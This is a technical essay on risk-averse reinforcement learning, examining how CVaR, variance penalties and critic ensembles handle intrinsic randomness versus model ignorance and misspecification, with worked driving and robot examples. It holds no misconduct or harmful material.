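# Intrinsic randomness and model ignorance in safety claims for risk-averse agents

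## Chance, ignorance and risk-averse agents

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from trial and reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Most agents look for the policy with the highest total reward on average. A risk-averse agent accepts a lower average in exchange for fewer or milder bad outcomes, which is attractive when a single bad outcome matters a great deal, as in medical treatment.

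Designers often call risk-averse agents safe. A safety claim is a statement that a policy keeps a named harm below a stated rate under stated conditions. Risk aversion can seem a direct way to support such a claim, but most risk-averse methods address harm that occurs by chance even when the agent has the odds right. Harm can also occur because the agent has the odds wrong.

### Returns, and two ways to be careful about them

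The return is the total reward an agent collects from a given point onward, usually with a discount on later rewards. Three rewards of 1 with a discount factor of 0.9 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

Even under a fixed policy, the return can vary from one run to the next, and the return distribution gives the probability of each value. In an example with invented figures, an automated car reaches a junction where a building hides the side road. If it drives straight through, its return is 10 with probability 0.9, when the side road is empty, and −10 with probability 0.1, when another car comes out and forces an emergency stop. This distribution has an average of 8, a variance of 36 and a standard deviation of 6. If the car creeps forward instead, its return is 6 with probability 1.

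A critic is a learned function that predicts the return, or the return distribution, of a state and action. An ordinary critic would predict a return of 8 for driving through and 6 for creeping. A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution, often as a list of quantiles. With ten quantiles, it would predict one at −10 and nine at 10 for driving through. The return spread is the variance or quantile range of the distribution that a single critic predicts.

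Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 0.2, the worst fifth of outcomes for driving through is half emergency stops and half ordinary crossings, so the CVaR is 0, compared with 6 for creeping. At α = 1, CVaR is the average over all outcomes, which is 8 for driving through and 6 for creeping. The two actions tie at α = 0.5, so a CVaR-averse agent, which maximises CVaR, creeps at any α below 0.5.

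A variance-averse policy maximises the average return minus a penalty on the variance or standard deviation. With a penalty of λ times the standard deviation, driving through scores 8 − 6λ and creeping scores 6, so the car creeps once λ exceeds one third. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried a penalty of this kind in a small grid with a cliff. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 10 for reaching the goal, and wind knocks an agent on the ledge over with probability 5%. The path along the ledge returns 4.8 on average, and the path away from it always returns 4. With λ = 0.5, the agents learned to keep off the ledge, giving up 0.8 points of average return for a certain return.

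### A coin, a dictionary and a bad assumption

Aleatoric uncertainty, or intrinsic randomness, is variation in outcomes that remains however much data the agent has. Epistemic uncertainty, or model ignorance, is uncertainty about which model is right, which more data would reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but can remove the uncertainty about the word by checking a dictionary.

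A coin of unknown bias illustrates both chance and ignorance. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) plots two distributions for an observer who has seen n heads and n tails. The first is the observer's belief about the coin's bias, which narrows around one half as n grows. From a uniform prior, its standard deviation is about 0.22 for n = 1 and 0.05 for n = 50. The second is the distribution of a single toss, which is what a distributional critic learns. It tends to put its mass at 0 and 1, and for a fair coin its standard deviation stays at 0.5 however many tosses the observer has seen.

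The same distinction applies to returns. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023) point out in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* that uncertainty about the average return shrinks, on average, as data come in, whereas the randomness of the return itself does not depend on the data. A standard exploration rule picks the action whose average return could be highest given what the agent knows. An agent that confused the two kinds of uncertainty and applied this rule to the return itself would keep choosing the noisiest action forever.

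Neither kind of uncertainty covers misspecification, where every model under consideration is wrong, and more data of the same kind does not fix it. Suppose a machine lays the coin down alternating heads and tails, while the observer considers only models in which the tosses are independent. After fifty of each, the observer's belief about the bias is as narrow as it was for the fair coin, and the predicted spread of the next toss is again 0.5, although the true spread is zero. A million more tosses would narrow the belief further without correcting the prediction. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a misspecified model's predictions can differ from the process that generates the data at every sample size.

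### Splitting the variance

A standard identity, the law of total variance, puts chance and ignorance side by side. Let Z be the return and M the unknown model that generates it:

Var(Z) = E[Var(Z | M)] + Var(E[Z | M])

The first term is the randomness each candidate model predicts, averaged over the candidates. The second measures how much the candidates' average returns differ. For the coin, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, the total is 0.25 in all three cases below. Before any toss, the first term is 0.167 and the second is 0.083. After one head and one tail they are 0.20 and 0.05, and after fifty of each they are 0.248 and 0.002. An observer who looked only at the total therefore couldn't tell how much was known about the coin.

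Suppose the designers of the car at the junction have two models of the side road and think them equally likely. In the quiet model no car ever comes out, so driving through always returns 10. In the busy model a car comes out one time in five, so driving through returns 6 on average, with a variance of 64. The first term is then 32, the average of 0 and 64, and the second is 4, the variance of 10 and 6. They add up to 36, the same variance as under the single model with a one-in-ten risk. The whole return distribution for one crossing also matches that of the single model, so CVaR and the variance penalty are the same too.

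Over many crossings, chance and ignorance lead to different probabilities of repeated emergency stops. If each crossing carries its own independent risk of one in ten, the probability of four or more emergency stops in ten crossings is about 1.3%. If the road is quiet all day or busy all day, and nobody knows which, the probability is about 6%. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warned structural engineers that ignorance makes random events depend on one another, and that an analyst who treats ignorance as chance can miss this dependence. The effect matters for claims about a fleet of cars or a year of driving, because they cover many crossings.

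In practice, agents use critics to estimate both intrinsic randomness and model ignorance. The spread of returns predicted by one critic is an estimate of intrinsic randomness. To estimate model ignorance, a designer can train several critics separately and measure critic disagreement, which is the variance of the average returns they predict. Critic disagreement reflects only differences among the trained critics, so it doesn't reveal an error they all share.

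### What the risk measure leaves out

An agent normally computes its CVaR or variance penalty under a nominal model, a single model of the world that it has learned or assumed. Many safety claims rest on a confusion about what the resulting number measures. It accounts for the randomness in that model but doesn't show whether the model is right.

A change to the junction example shows how bad this can get. Suppose creeping forward leaves room for cyclists to pass on the inside, one creep in five ends in a collision with a return of −100, and no cyclist appeared in the training data. The true average return of creeping is −15.2. The nominal model still predicts a return of 6 with no spread, so creeping has a CVaR of 6 at every α and a variance penalty of zero at every λ. Greater risk aversion then only strengthens the agent's preference for creeping, whose hazard is missing from its training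 data. Other model errors do less harm. If the model's only error is to assume that cars leave the side road one time in ten when the true rate is three in ten, creeping remains the better choice and the cautious agent comes out ahead.

Cyclists who are on the road but missing from the training data are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions an agent is trained in and those it is used in. A state, action or change in dynamics that the training data do not cover is called out-of-distribution (OOD). The grid with the cliff had no distribution shift. The chance of wind was 5% throughout, so the agents could learn it, and the falls that Clements and colleagues counted measure protection against a danger the agents could sample during training.

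Part of the confusion may come from the way research gives the two kinds of uncertainty different uses. Clements and colleagues pair aleatoric uncertainty with risk-sensitive behaviour and epistemic uncertainty with exploration, where an agent seeks out what it does not know. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) begins with a similar pairing, though it also describes methods that guard against a whole set of possible models. The pairing makes sense during training, when ignorance is an opportunity to learn. Once the agent is in use, ignorance is also a source of harm, and its remedies differ from those for chance. The agent can gather information or hand over to a fallback, a simple backup behaviour such as stopping.

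### Is the distinction real?

A serious objection to all this is that "random" and "unknown" do not name two different things in the world. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic, or unknown, if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by collecting data or refining the model, and aleatory, or random, if not.

The car behind the building illustrates the distinction. A car is either there or not, and nothing about it is random at the moment of decision. For an agent that cannot see past the building, the one-in-ten risk is still chance, because even years of crossings would teach it only the rate, not whether a car is there next time. For an agent that can stop and edge forward far enough to see, the same risk is ignorance. If looking carried no penalty, that agent could drive through the nine times in ten that the way is clear and creep the other time, averaging 9.6 instead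 of 8. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a parallel example from classification, in which two classes overlap on one measured feature but separate cleanly once the learner adds a second. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* applies the point to chatbots, whose uncertainty about what a user wants is irreducible given the conversation so far but reducible if they may ask another question.

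Researchers also disagree about how to classify the error that arises when a model is too simple. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count it as epistemic, because a richer class of models could remove it. Others, according to an ICLR blog post, count it as aleatoric, because infinite data would not remove it. Using the separate term "misspecification" avoids this disagreement. The division between chance and ignorance also depends on the formulas used, even when the models are the same. Clements and colleagues compare candidate models quantile by quantile instead of by their averages. For the junction with a quiet and a busy model, their formulas give 16 for chance and 20 for ignorance, while the law of total variance gave 32 and 4 from the same beliefs and with the same total of 36. Even when the definitions are distinct, estimates of the two quantities may be strongly correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues,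 whose results the same blog post reports, found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for the two estimates in all twelve methods they tested.

Some researchers conclude that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should be dropped. A National Academies review of a report on earthquake hazard asked whether analysts need it, given how much the epistemic part depends on the models they select. The later conference version of *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that researchers use the two terms for more quantities than two terms can distinguish. It instead defines an agent's uncertainty as the loss the agent expects from its best available action, judged by its own beliefs. The reducible part is the average amount by which further data would lower that loss, and it is defined only once the loss function, the learning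 method and the policy for gathering data are specified.

At the junction, the last of these is whether the car may stop and look. So the objection is correct, but it does not make the distinction arbitrary. What the car can observe and which models the designers allow together determine what counts as chance, and two designers who make the same choices should agree on it. The objection applies most strongly to anyone who writes "random" in a safety claim without stating those choices.

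It also does not solve the problem of a wrong model. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that an action can be optimal by an agent's beliefs however poorly those beliefs match reality. Checking the match requires a comparison with some outside source of truth. Suppose the car's nominal model puts the chance of another car coming out at one in ten, when the true chance is three in ten. The model predicts an average return of 8 for driving through and, by its own variance, a mean squared error of 36. The true average is 4, the true variance is 84, and the actual mean squared error is 100, of which 16 is the squared gap between the predicted and true averages. Nobody could work out the actual error from the predicted error alone. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), a response to this line of work, adds a separate bias term for the match with reality alongside the terms for uncertainty.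 Engineers face the same difficulty with wind on buildings. The wind is random, but Li, Valdebenito and colleagues observe in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (2026) that the model of its randomness comes from historical data and is itself imperfect knowledge.

Anyone making a safety claim therefore has to name the model under which something counts as random. For example, someone who claims that driving through causes an emergency stop on one crossing in ten also has to state that the car cannot see past the building, that cars leave the side road independently of one another, and that the rate comes from, say, weekday traffic. A critic can then check each of these statements.

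## Theory: which model errors a tail-averse objective covers

A CVaR-averse agent gets some protection against a wrong model, and a designer can work out exactly how much by using a second definition of CVaR, called its dual form. This result is the best defence available for the claim that risk aversion makes an agent safe under model error, because it is a theorem whose conditions a critic can check.

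### The worst average within a factor of 1/α

Besides being the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, CVaR is the lowest average return that anyone could produce by changing the model's probabilities without raising any of them by more than a factor of 1/α. With Z as the return under the nominal model,

CVaR_α(Z) = min E[ξZ], over all ξ with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

Here ξ multiplies the probability of each outcome. A multiplier of 3 makes an outcome three times as likely as in the model, and the condition E[ξ] = 1 keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The lowest possible average comes from multiplying the probabilities of outcomes by 1/α, starting with the worst, until the new probabilities add up to one. This covers exactly the worst fraction α of outcomes, so the two definitions agree.

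Suppose a crash gives a return of −100, a safe run gives 10, and the nominal model puts the chance of a crash at 0.01. The average return is 8.9. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of runs contains all the crashes and some safe runs, so the CVaR is (0.01 × −100 + 0.09 × 10) / 0.1 = −1. The average return would also be −1 if the true chance of a crash were 0.1, so the agent acts as though crashes were ten times as common as its model predicts. It would choose a different action with a certain return of 5, which gives a higher average return whenever the true chance of a crash is above about 4.5%.

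Likewise, in the junction example, driving straight through tied with creeping at α = 0.5, because that α doubles the one-in-ten risk of an emergency stop and lowers the average return to 6. If the true risk were three in ten, any α of one third or less would cover the error.

The theorem guarantees that if no outcome's true probability exceeds 1/α times its modelled probability, the true average return is at least the CVaR that the agent computed. But people who cite CVaR usually care about the tail, which this guarantee doesn't cover. In the crash example with a true crash probability of 0.1, the worst tenth of runs are all crashes, so the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is −100, while the agent computed −1. The same factor of 1/α can't cover both chance and model error, so a designer who wants a lower bound on the true CVaR at α = 0.1 that holds under tenfold errors needs to compute CVaR at α = 0.01,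 which allows a factor of ten for each.

### Penalties on spread

Variance-averse policies have a similar defence. Let m and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the return Z. For any multipliers ξ, the reweighted average is m + E[(ξ − 1)(Z − m)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is at least −σ√d, where d = E[(ξ − 1)²] is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the model's. Subtracting a penalty of λσ from m therefore gives the worst average return over all models in the chi-squared ball d ≤ λ² around the nominal model.

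In the crash example σ is about 10.9, so λ = 0.5 gives a score of about 3.4, which would be the plain average if the chance of a crash were 6%. At the junction, driving through tied with creeping when λ was one third. That penalty has the same effect as assuming a one-in-five risk of an emergency stop, the same risk that α = 0.5 implied.

The match with a ball of models fails if the multipliers would have to be negative. *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (2018) shows that, to avoid this in a sample of n returns, the variance must be large enough relative to the squared gap between the best return and the average. A rare jackpot violates this condition. An action that returns 10 with probability 0.99 and 1,000 with probability 0.01 has an average of 19.9 and a standard deviation of about 98.5, so at λ = 0.5 it scores about −29, although it never returns less than 10. No probabilities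 over those two outcomes give an average of −29, so an agent that avoids the action because of this score gives up the chance of a large return without gaining robustness.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, used the link in the other direction. A variance penalty is awkward to optimise directly when fitting a model, so they substituted a worst case over nearby distributions. This improved performance on test data in several classification problems. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), for a whole family of divergences, including chi-squared, taking the worst case over a small ball is equivalent to penalising variance, up to leading order in the radius.

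Entropic risk is another common objective, with the score −(1/γ) log E[exp(−γZ)]. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) notes that for mild risk aversion, an objective of this kind is roughly the average return minus a multiple of the variance; the multiple is γ/2 in this notation. *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) shows that entropic risk, too, has a worst-case reading. In terms of returns, the score is the minimum, over alternative distributions q, of the average return under q plus 1/γ times the relative entropy of q from the nominal model. The entropy term is a penalty that grows as q moves away from the model, rather than a hard boundary. With γ = 0.02, the crash example scores about 6.1, and the minimizing distribution has a crash chance of about 8.4%.

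### Outcomes the model rules out

If the modelled chance of a crash is instead zero, the CVaR is 10 at every α and the entropic score is 10 at every γ. The standard deviation is zero, so the penalty is zero at every λ. All three objectives multiply the model's probabilities by weights, so a probability of zero stays zero. The car's risk measure did not account for the unseen cyclists at the junction for the same reason.

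Osogami restricts the alternative distributions to outcomes that the nominal distribution already includes. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that relative-entropy balls, and balls built on a version of the chi-squared divergence, leave out every distribution that gives weight to an outcome the nominal one excludes. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) observes that when the nominal model is a table of observed frequencies, every distribution in such a ball gives positive probability only to events already in the data.

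A neural network rarely outputs an exact zero, but this helps less than it seems to. If the network puts the chance of a crash at one in a million, α = 0.1 raises it to one in 100,000 and the CVaR is 9.999. Covering a true chance of 0.1 would take α = 0.00001. At that level, the CVaR depends almost entirely on the tiny probabilities the network happens to produce in its extreme tail, where it has had the least data to learn from.

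A different kind of ball, the Wasserstein ball, can contain models with unseen outcomes. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, multiplied by how far it has to move. If the distance between two outcomes is the difference in their returns, moving 1% of the probability from 10 to −100 gives a distance of 0.01 × 110 = 1.1. A Wasserstein ball of radius 1.1 around the model without crashes therefore contains a model with 1% crashes. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* recommends Wasserstein balls for rare events for this reason.

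The designer still has to know that crashes are possible and choose a sensible way to measure distance. If the designer measures distance by return, as in the example, the radius lowers every action's worst-case average by the same 1.1, as long as returns can go low enough, so the agent's choice never changes. For the ball to affect behaviour, the distance has to reflect the physical situation, for example how much more slippery the road would have to be before the car crashed.

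### One budget for the whole run

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) shows which model errors CVaR covers when an agent acts many times. The probability of a trajectory, a complete sequence of states, is the product of its transition probabilities. The paper considers an adversary who multiplies each transition probability by some factor, provided that the product of the factors along any trajectory is at most 1/α. The CVaR of the total return then equals the worst average return the adversary can cause. In the paper's words, "the worst cannot happen at each time", because the 1/α limit applies to the whole trajectory and not to each transition separately.

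At α = 0.05, the product can be at most 20. If the error is the same at every step, then over 100 steps the factor per step can be at most the hundredth root of 20, or about 1.03. CVaR at this seemingly cautious level therefore covers a uniform error of about 3% per step.

How much this matters depends on how the harm comes about. CVaR covers nearly the whole twentyfold error when the harm is rare and happens at most once. For example, a robot might have a modelled crash chance of one in 10,000 at each of 100 steps, with a crash ending the run. No trajectory contains more than one crash, so the adversary can apply the full factor of 20 to the crash probability at every step and stay within the budget. This raises the chance of a crash during the run from about 1% to about 18%.

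A tail-averse objective may not cover a model error that recurs at each step. Suppose the robot loses 1 point whenever a wheel slips, and its model puts the chance of a slip at 10% per step. Over 100 steps, the average return is −10 and the CVaR at α = 0.05 is about −16.6. If a wet floor doubles the chance of a slip, the true average is −20, which is below the CVaR. The theorem guarantees that the true average is no lower than the CVaR only for slip rates up to about 10.3%. For this return, the bound holds up to about 16.6%, but that limit can't be determined from α alone. A wrong friction estimate, a heavier load or a worn brake would all produce errors that recur in this way.

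Osogami had earlier analysed iterated CVaR, which copes better with recurring errors. It applies the risk measure at every step to the value of the next state, instead of once to the total return. He proved that it equals the worst average return when every transition probability may rise by a factor of up to 1/α at every step. With α = 0.5 per step, it covers the wet floor exactly, and the robot's score is −20. With α = 0.05 per step, the worst case is a slip at every step and a score of −100. Chow and colleagues call iterated CVaR "very conservative", and in the example it is. A designer can accept the lost performance in exchange for protection against persistent errors. But readers can't tell which errors a safety claim covers unless they know whether its α applies to the total return or to each step.

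Because the budget is shared, a bad event partway through a run can remove the agent's allowance for model error. In the method of Chow and colleagues, the agent keeps its current risk level as an additional state variable. This level starts at α, and after each transition the agent multiplies it by the factor that the adversary would have applied to that transition's probability. Suppose an agent with α = 0.1 meets a bad event that had a probability of 0.01 under its model, and the adversary would have multiplied that probability by 10. The agent's risk level rises to 1, where CVaR is the ordinary average, so from then on it relies entirely on its nominal model. This is consistent if the event was bad luck, since the unlucky tail that the agent was guarding against has already arrived. But if the model was wrong, the response is backwards, because such an unlikely event is evidence against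 the model and the agent responds by dropping its allowance for model error.

### A radius that ignores the data

The designer sets α in advance, and the definition of CVaR doesn't make α depend on how much the agent has seen. Suppose two agents estimate the chance of a crash from experience, one from 1 crash in 100 runs and the other from 100 crashes in 10,000. Both estimate 1%, and both compute the same CVaR at every α. Yet a standard one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the true chance is about 4.7% for the first agent and 1.2% for the second. At α = 0.5 both agents allow for a chance of up to 2%, which is too little for the first agent and more than the second needs.

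The mismatch is worse when there have been no crashes. An agent with 20 safe runs and one with 3,000 both get a CVaR of 10, but the first can't reasonably exclude a crash chance of 14%, while the second can exclude anything much above 0.1%.

Statisticians have ways to size a ball from data. In the sampling version of the variance penalty in *Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization*, the penalty is the standard deviation times the square root of 2ρ/n, where ρ is a constant, so it shrinks as the number of observations n grows. An agent whose λ stays at 0.5 has the same ball after twenty runs as after twenty million, so its penalty can't be read as an allowance for limited data. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) likewise explains that Wasserstein balls around observed frequencies are meaningful confidence sets for the true distribution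 when their radius is properly calibrated.

Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, apply the idea directly to CVaR. They object that CVaR guards against a set of distributions built around the best estimate, so it offers no protection when the estimate is so bad that the truth lies outside that set. They instead use a credal set, a set of distributions that are all plausible given the evidence. It contains every distribution whose likelihood on the relevant data is at least a fixed fraction of the best-fitting distribution's. After n runs without a crash, and with that fraction at 0.05, the set contains every crash chance p for which (1 − p)ⁿ is at least 0.05. For the two agents that CVaR treated as identical, with n = 20 and n = 3,000, the largest such p is 14% and 0.1%, and the worst average returns are −5.3 and 9.9, respectively.

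This set is another relative-entropy ball, but it also includes crashes that have never happened, because it uses the opposite direction of the divergence. Osogami's penalty becomes infinite when an alternative distribution adds an outcome that the model excludes. Löhr and colleagues measure from the estimate to the alternative, so a new outcome adds only a finite amount to the divergence, and that amount gets smaller relative to the radius when data are scarce. In their simulated driving task, a CVaR agent without such a set drove into hazards that it had rarely observed. The set still requires somebody to list a crash among the possible outcomes, and the runs that count as evidence have to resemble the conditions of use.

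A designer could try to make up for thin data by choosing a very small α. This widens the ball but also makes the estimate of CVaR less reliable, as Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) showed for financial portfolios in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*. They studied how much an estimated risk figure moves when one observation is added to a large sample. For CVaR estimated directly from past losses, the effect grows linearly with the size of the new loss, with a slope of 1/α and no upper limit. The effect on value at risk, the quantile that marks where the worst fraction α begins, has a ceiling. In one of their data sets, with 1,000 loss scenarios, CVaR at the 1% level was 9.291 million dollars. By their formula, adding a single loss of 20 million would raise it by about 12%.

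In the crash example with α = 0.1 and 100 runs of experience, every observed crash lowers the estimated CVaR by 11. If the true chance of a crash is 0.01, the correct figure is −1. But 37% of agents will see no crash and compute 10, another 37% will see one and compute −1, and 18% will see two and compute −12. So over a third of these cautious agents would see no risk, purely because of which 100 runs they got. With a smaller α, each observed crash lowers the estimate by more, but agents that saw no crash still compute 10.

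Cont and colleagues concluded that value at risk gives the more robust measurement procedure. That conclusion does not apply to an agent that optimises the measure. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, first posted in 2018, finds that in many simple problems optimising CVaR generally gives robust solutions, while optimising value at risk generally does not. A small calculation suggests why. With a modelled crash chance of 4%, value at risk at the 5% level is 10, the same as with no crashes. If the true chance is 6%, it is −100. An agent that maximises value at risk therefore has an incentive to take actions whose crash chance is just under the threshold, where a small model error does the most damage. CVaR at the same level is already −78 at a crash chance of 4%. So an agent should probably still prefer CVaR, provided its designer treats the computed value as a noisy estimate.

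### One risk measure for chance and ignorance

So far the agent has had a single nominal model. A defender of CVaR can reply that this is the real mistake, and that the agent should instead assign probabilities to a collection of plausible models and take the CVaR of the mixture's return distribution. Both chance and ignorance then contribute to the tail.

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) develops this argument with the example of an automated taxi choosing a route. The taxi does not know the day's traffic in the morning but can learn about it, whereas delays at lights and pedestrian crossings remain random. A direct route through the centre is fastest on average, but heavy traffic combined with long waits at the lights sometimes makes it extremely slow. Missing a train is equally bad for the passenger whatever caused the delay, and a method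 that considers only one source of delay can overlook the risk of both occurring together.

A simple example shows how the CVaR of a mixture of models can differ from the average of their separate CVaRs. Ten equally probable models each predict the outcome of an action with certainty. One predicts a crash, with a value of −100, and nine predict a safe run, with a value of 10. Because each model is certain, its CVaR equals its prediction, and the average of the ten CVaRs is −1. In the mixture, the worst tenth of outcomes is the crash predicted by one model, so the CVaR at α = 0.1 is −100.

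The CVaR of a mixture of models is never higher than the average of their separate CVaRs. Stachowicz and Levine (2024) prove this inequality in *RACER* and build a driving system on it. The dual form, in which an adversary changes the probabilities of outcomes, explains why it holds. When a designer averages separate CVaRs, the adversary can change probabilities only within each model. In the mixture, the adversary can also make the bad models more probable, and this wider choice can lower the worst case but not raise it.

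A designer could instead work out the average return under each model and take the CVaR of those averages. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis study a version of this, because they think that risk from ignorance about the model matters more in reinforcement learning. The three calculations give different results at α = 0.1:

| Situation | CVaR of the mixture | Average of the models' CVaRs | CVaR of the models' averages |
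|---|---|---|---|
| One model in ten predicts a certain crash, nine predict a safe run | −100 | −1 | −100 |
| All ten models give a crash chance of 10% | −100 | −100 | −1 |
| All ten models predict a safe run, and all are wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first two rows support Rigter and colleagues, since only the mixture responds fully to both kinds of danger. This is a good argument for a single decision with no opportunity to learn, where one risk measure is enough to choose the action.

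In the same rows, a crash that is certain under one model in ten and a known 10% chance of a crash both give −100. They call for different responses, but someone who sees only −100 in a safety report can't tell which response is needed. In the first case, one informative test shows whether the action is safe, and nine times in ten it is. In the second, more tests would only confirm the 10%, so the designer has to change the action or accept the risk.

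An agent that plans ahead can distinguish model ignorance from intrinsic randomness if it keeps track of its beliefs. Rigter and colleagues include the history of observations in the state, so the agent can plan to learn. Suppose α = 0.2, a safe alternative returns 5, and the agent can give up 1 to find out which of the ten models is right. Finding out first returns 9 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1. The CVaR is 6.5, above the safe 5, so the agent finds out first. If the crash chance is instead a known 10%, the agent has nothing to learn and takes the 5. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) later introduced 1R2R, an offline method that holds the belief fixed and so gives the agent no such reason to find out.

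The difference between chance and ignorance also reappears over repeated runs. Suppose the agent takes the action ten times, carrying on after any crash. If the same one of the ten models is right for all ten runs, there is a one-in-ten chance of ten crashes, and the CVaR of the total at α = 0.1 is −1,000. If each run has an independent 10% chance of a crash, the CVaR is about −213. A simulation that draws a new model from the mixture for every run gives −213 in both cases. To get −1,000 in the first case, the designer has to draw one model at the start and use it for every run.

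Putting both kinds of uncertainty into one measure does not enlarge the budget either. Rigter and colleagues prove that the CVaR of the mixture is a worst-case average. The adversary may change both the probabilities of the models and the transitions within each model, but the product of all the factors by which it changes them cannot exceed 1/α. Suppose one model in ten gives a crash chance of 10% and the other nine give zero. At α = 0.1, the budget covers either the pessimistic model being right or its crash chance being ten times too low, but not both. The CVaR is −1 in either case. If both are true, a crash is certain and the true return is −100. Covering that case requires a factor of 100, or α = 0.01. Löhr and colleagues avoid the trade-off by using two separate settings, one for how far into the tail of outcomes to look and one for how implausible a distribution may be before the agent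 ignores it.

Some experiments support applying a risk measure to a distribution of models. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a family of risk measures that, like CVaR, have a worst-case interpretation, and proves that the resulting problem is equivalent to a robust one. In simulated control tasks with safety constraints, its policies stayed safe across a range of altered test environments, even though the training data came from a single environment. These results are encouraging for the kinds of changes tested, but they are not evidence of safety under changes that none of the models include.

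That is the situation in the last row of the table. In Rigter and colleagues' theorem, the adversary can make a model more probable only if the agent already gave it some probability. Suppose all ten models are learned from logs of summer driving, and all predict a safe run on a road that is now icy. The CVaR of the mixture is 10 at every α. Ten more models learned from the same logs would probably make the same prediction.

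The objective gives no protection unless someone adds a model in which the car crashes on ice and decides how probable that model is. At α = 0.1, giving it a probability of one in a thousand lowers the CVaR from 10 to 8.9, and the agent still prefers the icy road to a guaranteed 5. The agent turns down the icy road only if the probability exceeds about one in 220, and the summer logs contain no data for estimating that probability.

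## Theory: what the spread of predicted returns says about unfamiliar states

An agent that has only driven in summer can't work out how dangerous an icy road is. It could still avoid a crash if it noticed that the road was unfamiliar and handed control to a fallback. A risk-averse agent's critic already produces a variance, which could serve as a warning if it rises in unfamiliar conditions. Whether it does depends on which variance it is and how the designer trained the critic.

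### Three meanings of "critic variance"

"Critic variance" can refer to return spread, to the variance output of a Gaussian critic, or to critic disagreement.

Return spread comes from a single distributional critic, which usually outputs quantiles and is trained with the quantile regression loss. For a quantile level τ, a prediction q and an observed return z, the loss is τ(z − q) if z is above q and (1 − τ)(q − z) if z is below. At τ = 0.1, a return below the prediction therefore lowers it nine times as much as a return above raises it. The two effects balance when one return in ten falls below the prediction, which makes it the 10% quantile.

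A Gaussian critic outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² directly. A common loss is ln σ + (z − μ)²/(2σ²), where the first term penalises wide predictions and the second penalises returns z far from the mean. The σ² that minimises this loss is the average squared gap between z and μ, so it also includes any error in the mean. A Gaussian also misses long tails of rare failures, as Stachowicz and Levine point out. For example, if the return is −100 with probability 0.01 and 10 otherwise, a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance gives a CVaR of about −20 at α = 0.01, while the true figure is −100.

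To measure critic disagreement, the designer trains several critics separately. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) measured it with ten networks for a simulated truck at junctions. Each new experience entered each network's training data with probability one half, so the networks learned from different but overlapping data.

Hoel and colleagues' method computes both return spread and critic disagreement. For return spread, it averages the ten critic networks' predicted distributions quantile by quantile and takes the variance across quantiles. For disagreement, it averages each network's quantiles and takes the variance of those averages across networks. If either variance exceeds its own threshold, the truck switches to a backup policy that stops before the junction if it still can. They needed the second calculation because, they state, neither a standard Q-learning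 network nor a single quantile network accounts for epistemic uncertainty.

The terms used in the literature don't reliably show whether a spread measures intrinsic randomness or model ignorance. Schmitt and colleagues note that the return distribution was originally called the "value distribution", although a value is an average return. Luis and colleagues use "value distribution" for an agent's beliefs about the average return, and they learn its quantiles with tools from distributional reinforcement learning. The range of their quantiles therefore measures model ignorance. To interpret a quantile range, a reader has to know what varied in the training targets. The range estimates intrinsic randomness if the outcomes of separate runs varied, and ignorance if the average return varied across candidate models.

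### Why return spread is a poor alarm

At a state the agent has visited often, quantile regression estimates the spread that noise causes in the returns. More data reduce the error in estimating the quantiles, which *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats as a separate quantity, but they don't reduce the noise itself. The distance between the 10% and 90% quantiles can therefore be the same after 20 runs as after 20,000.

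The loss has no term for a state the agent has never visited. The critic still outputs quantiles there, because a neural network gives an output for every input, but they come from weights fitted to other states. The loss does not reward the network for spreading its quantiles apart where it has no data.

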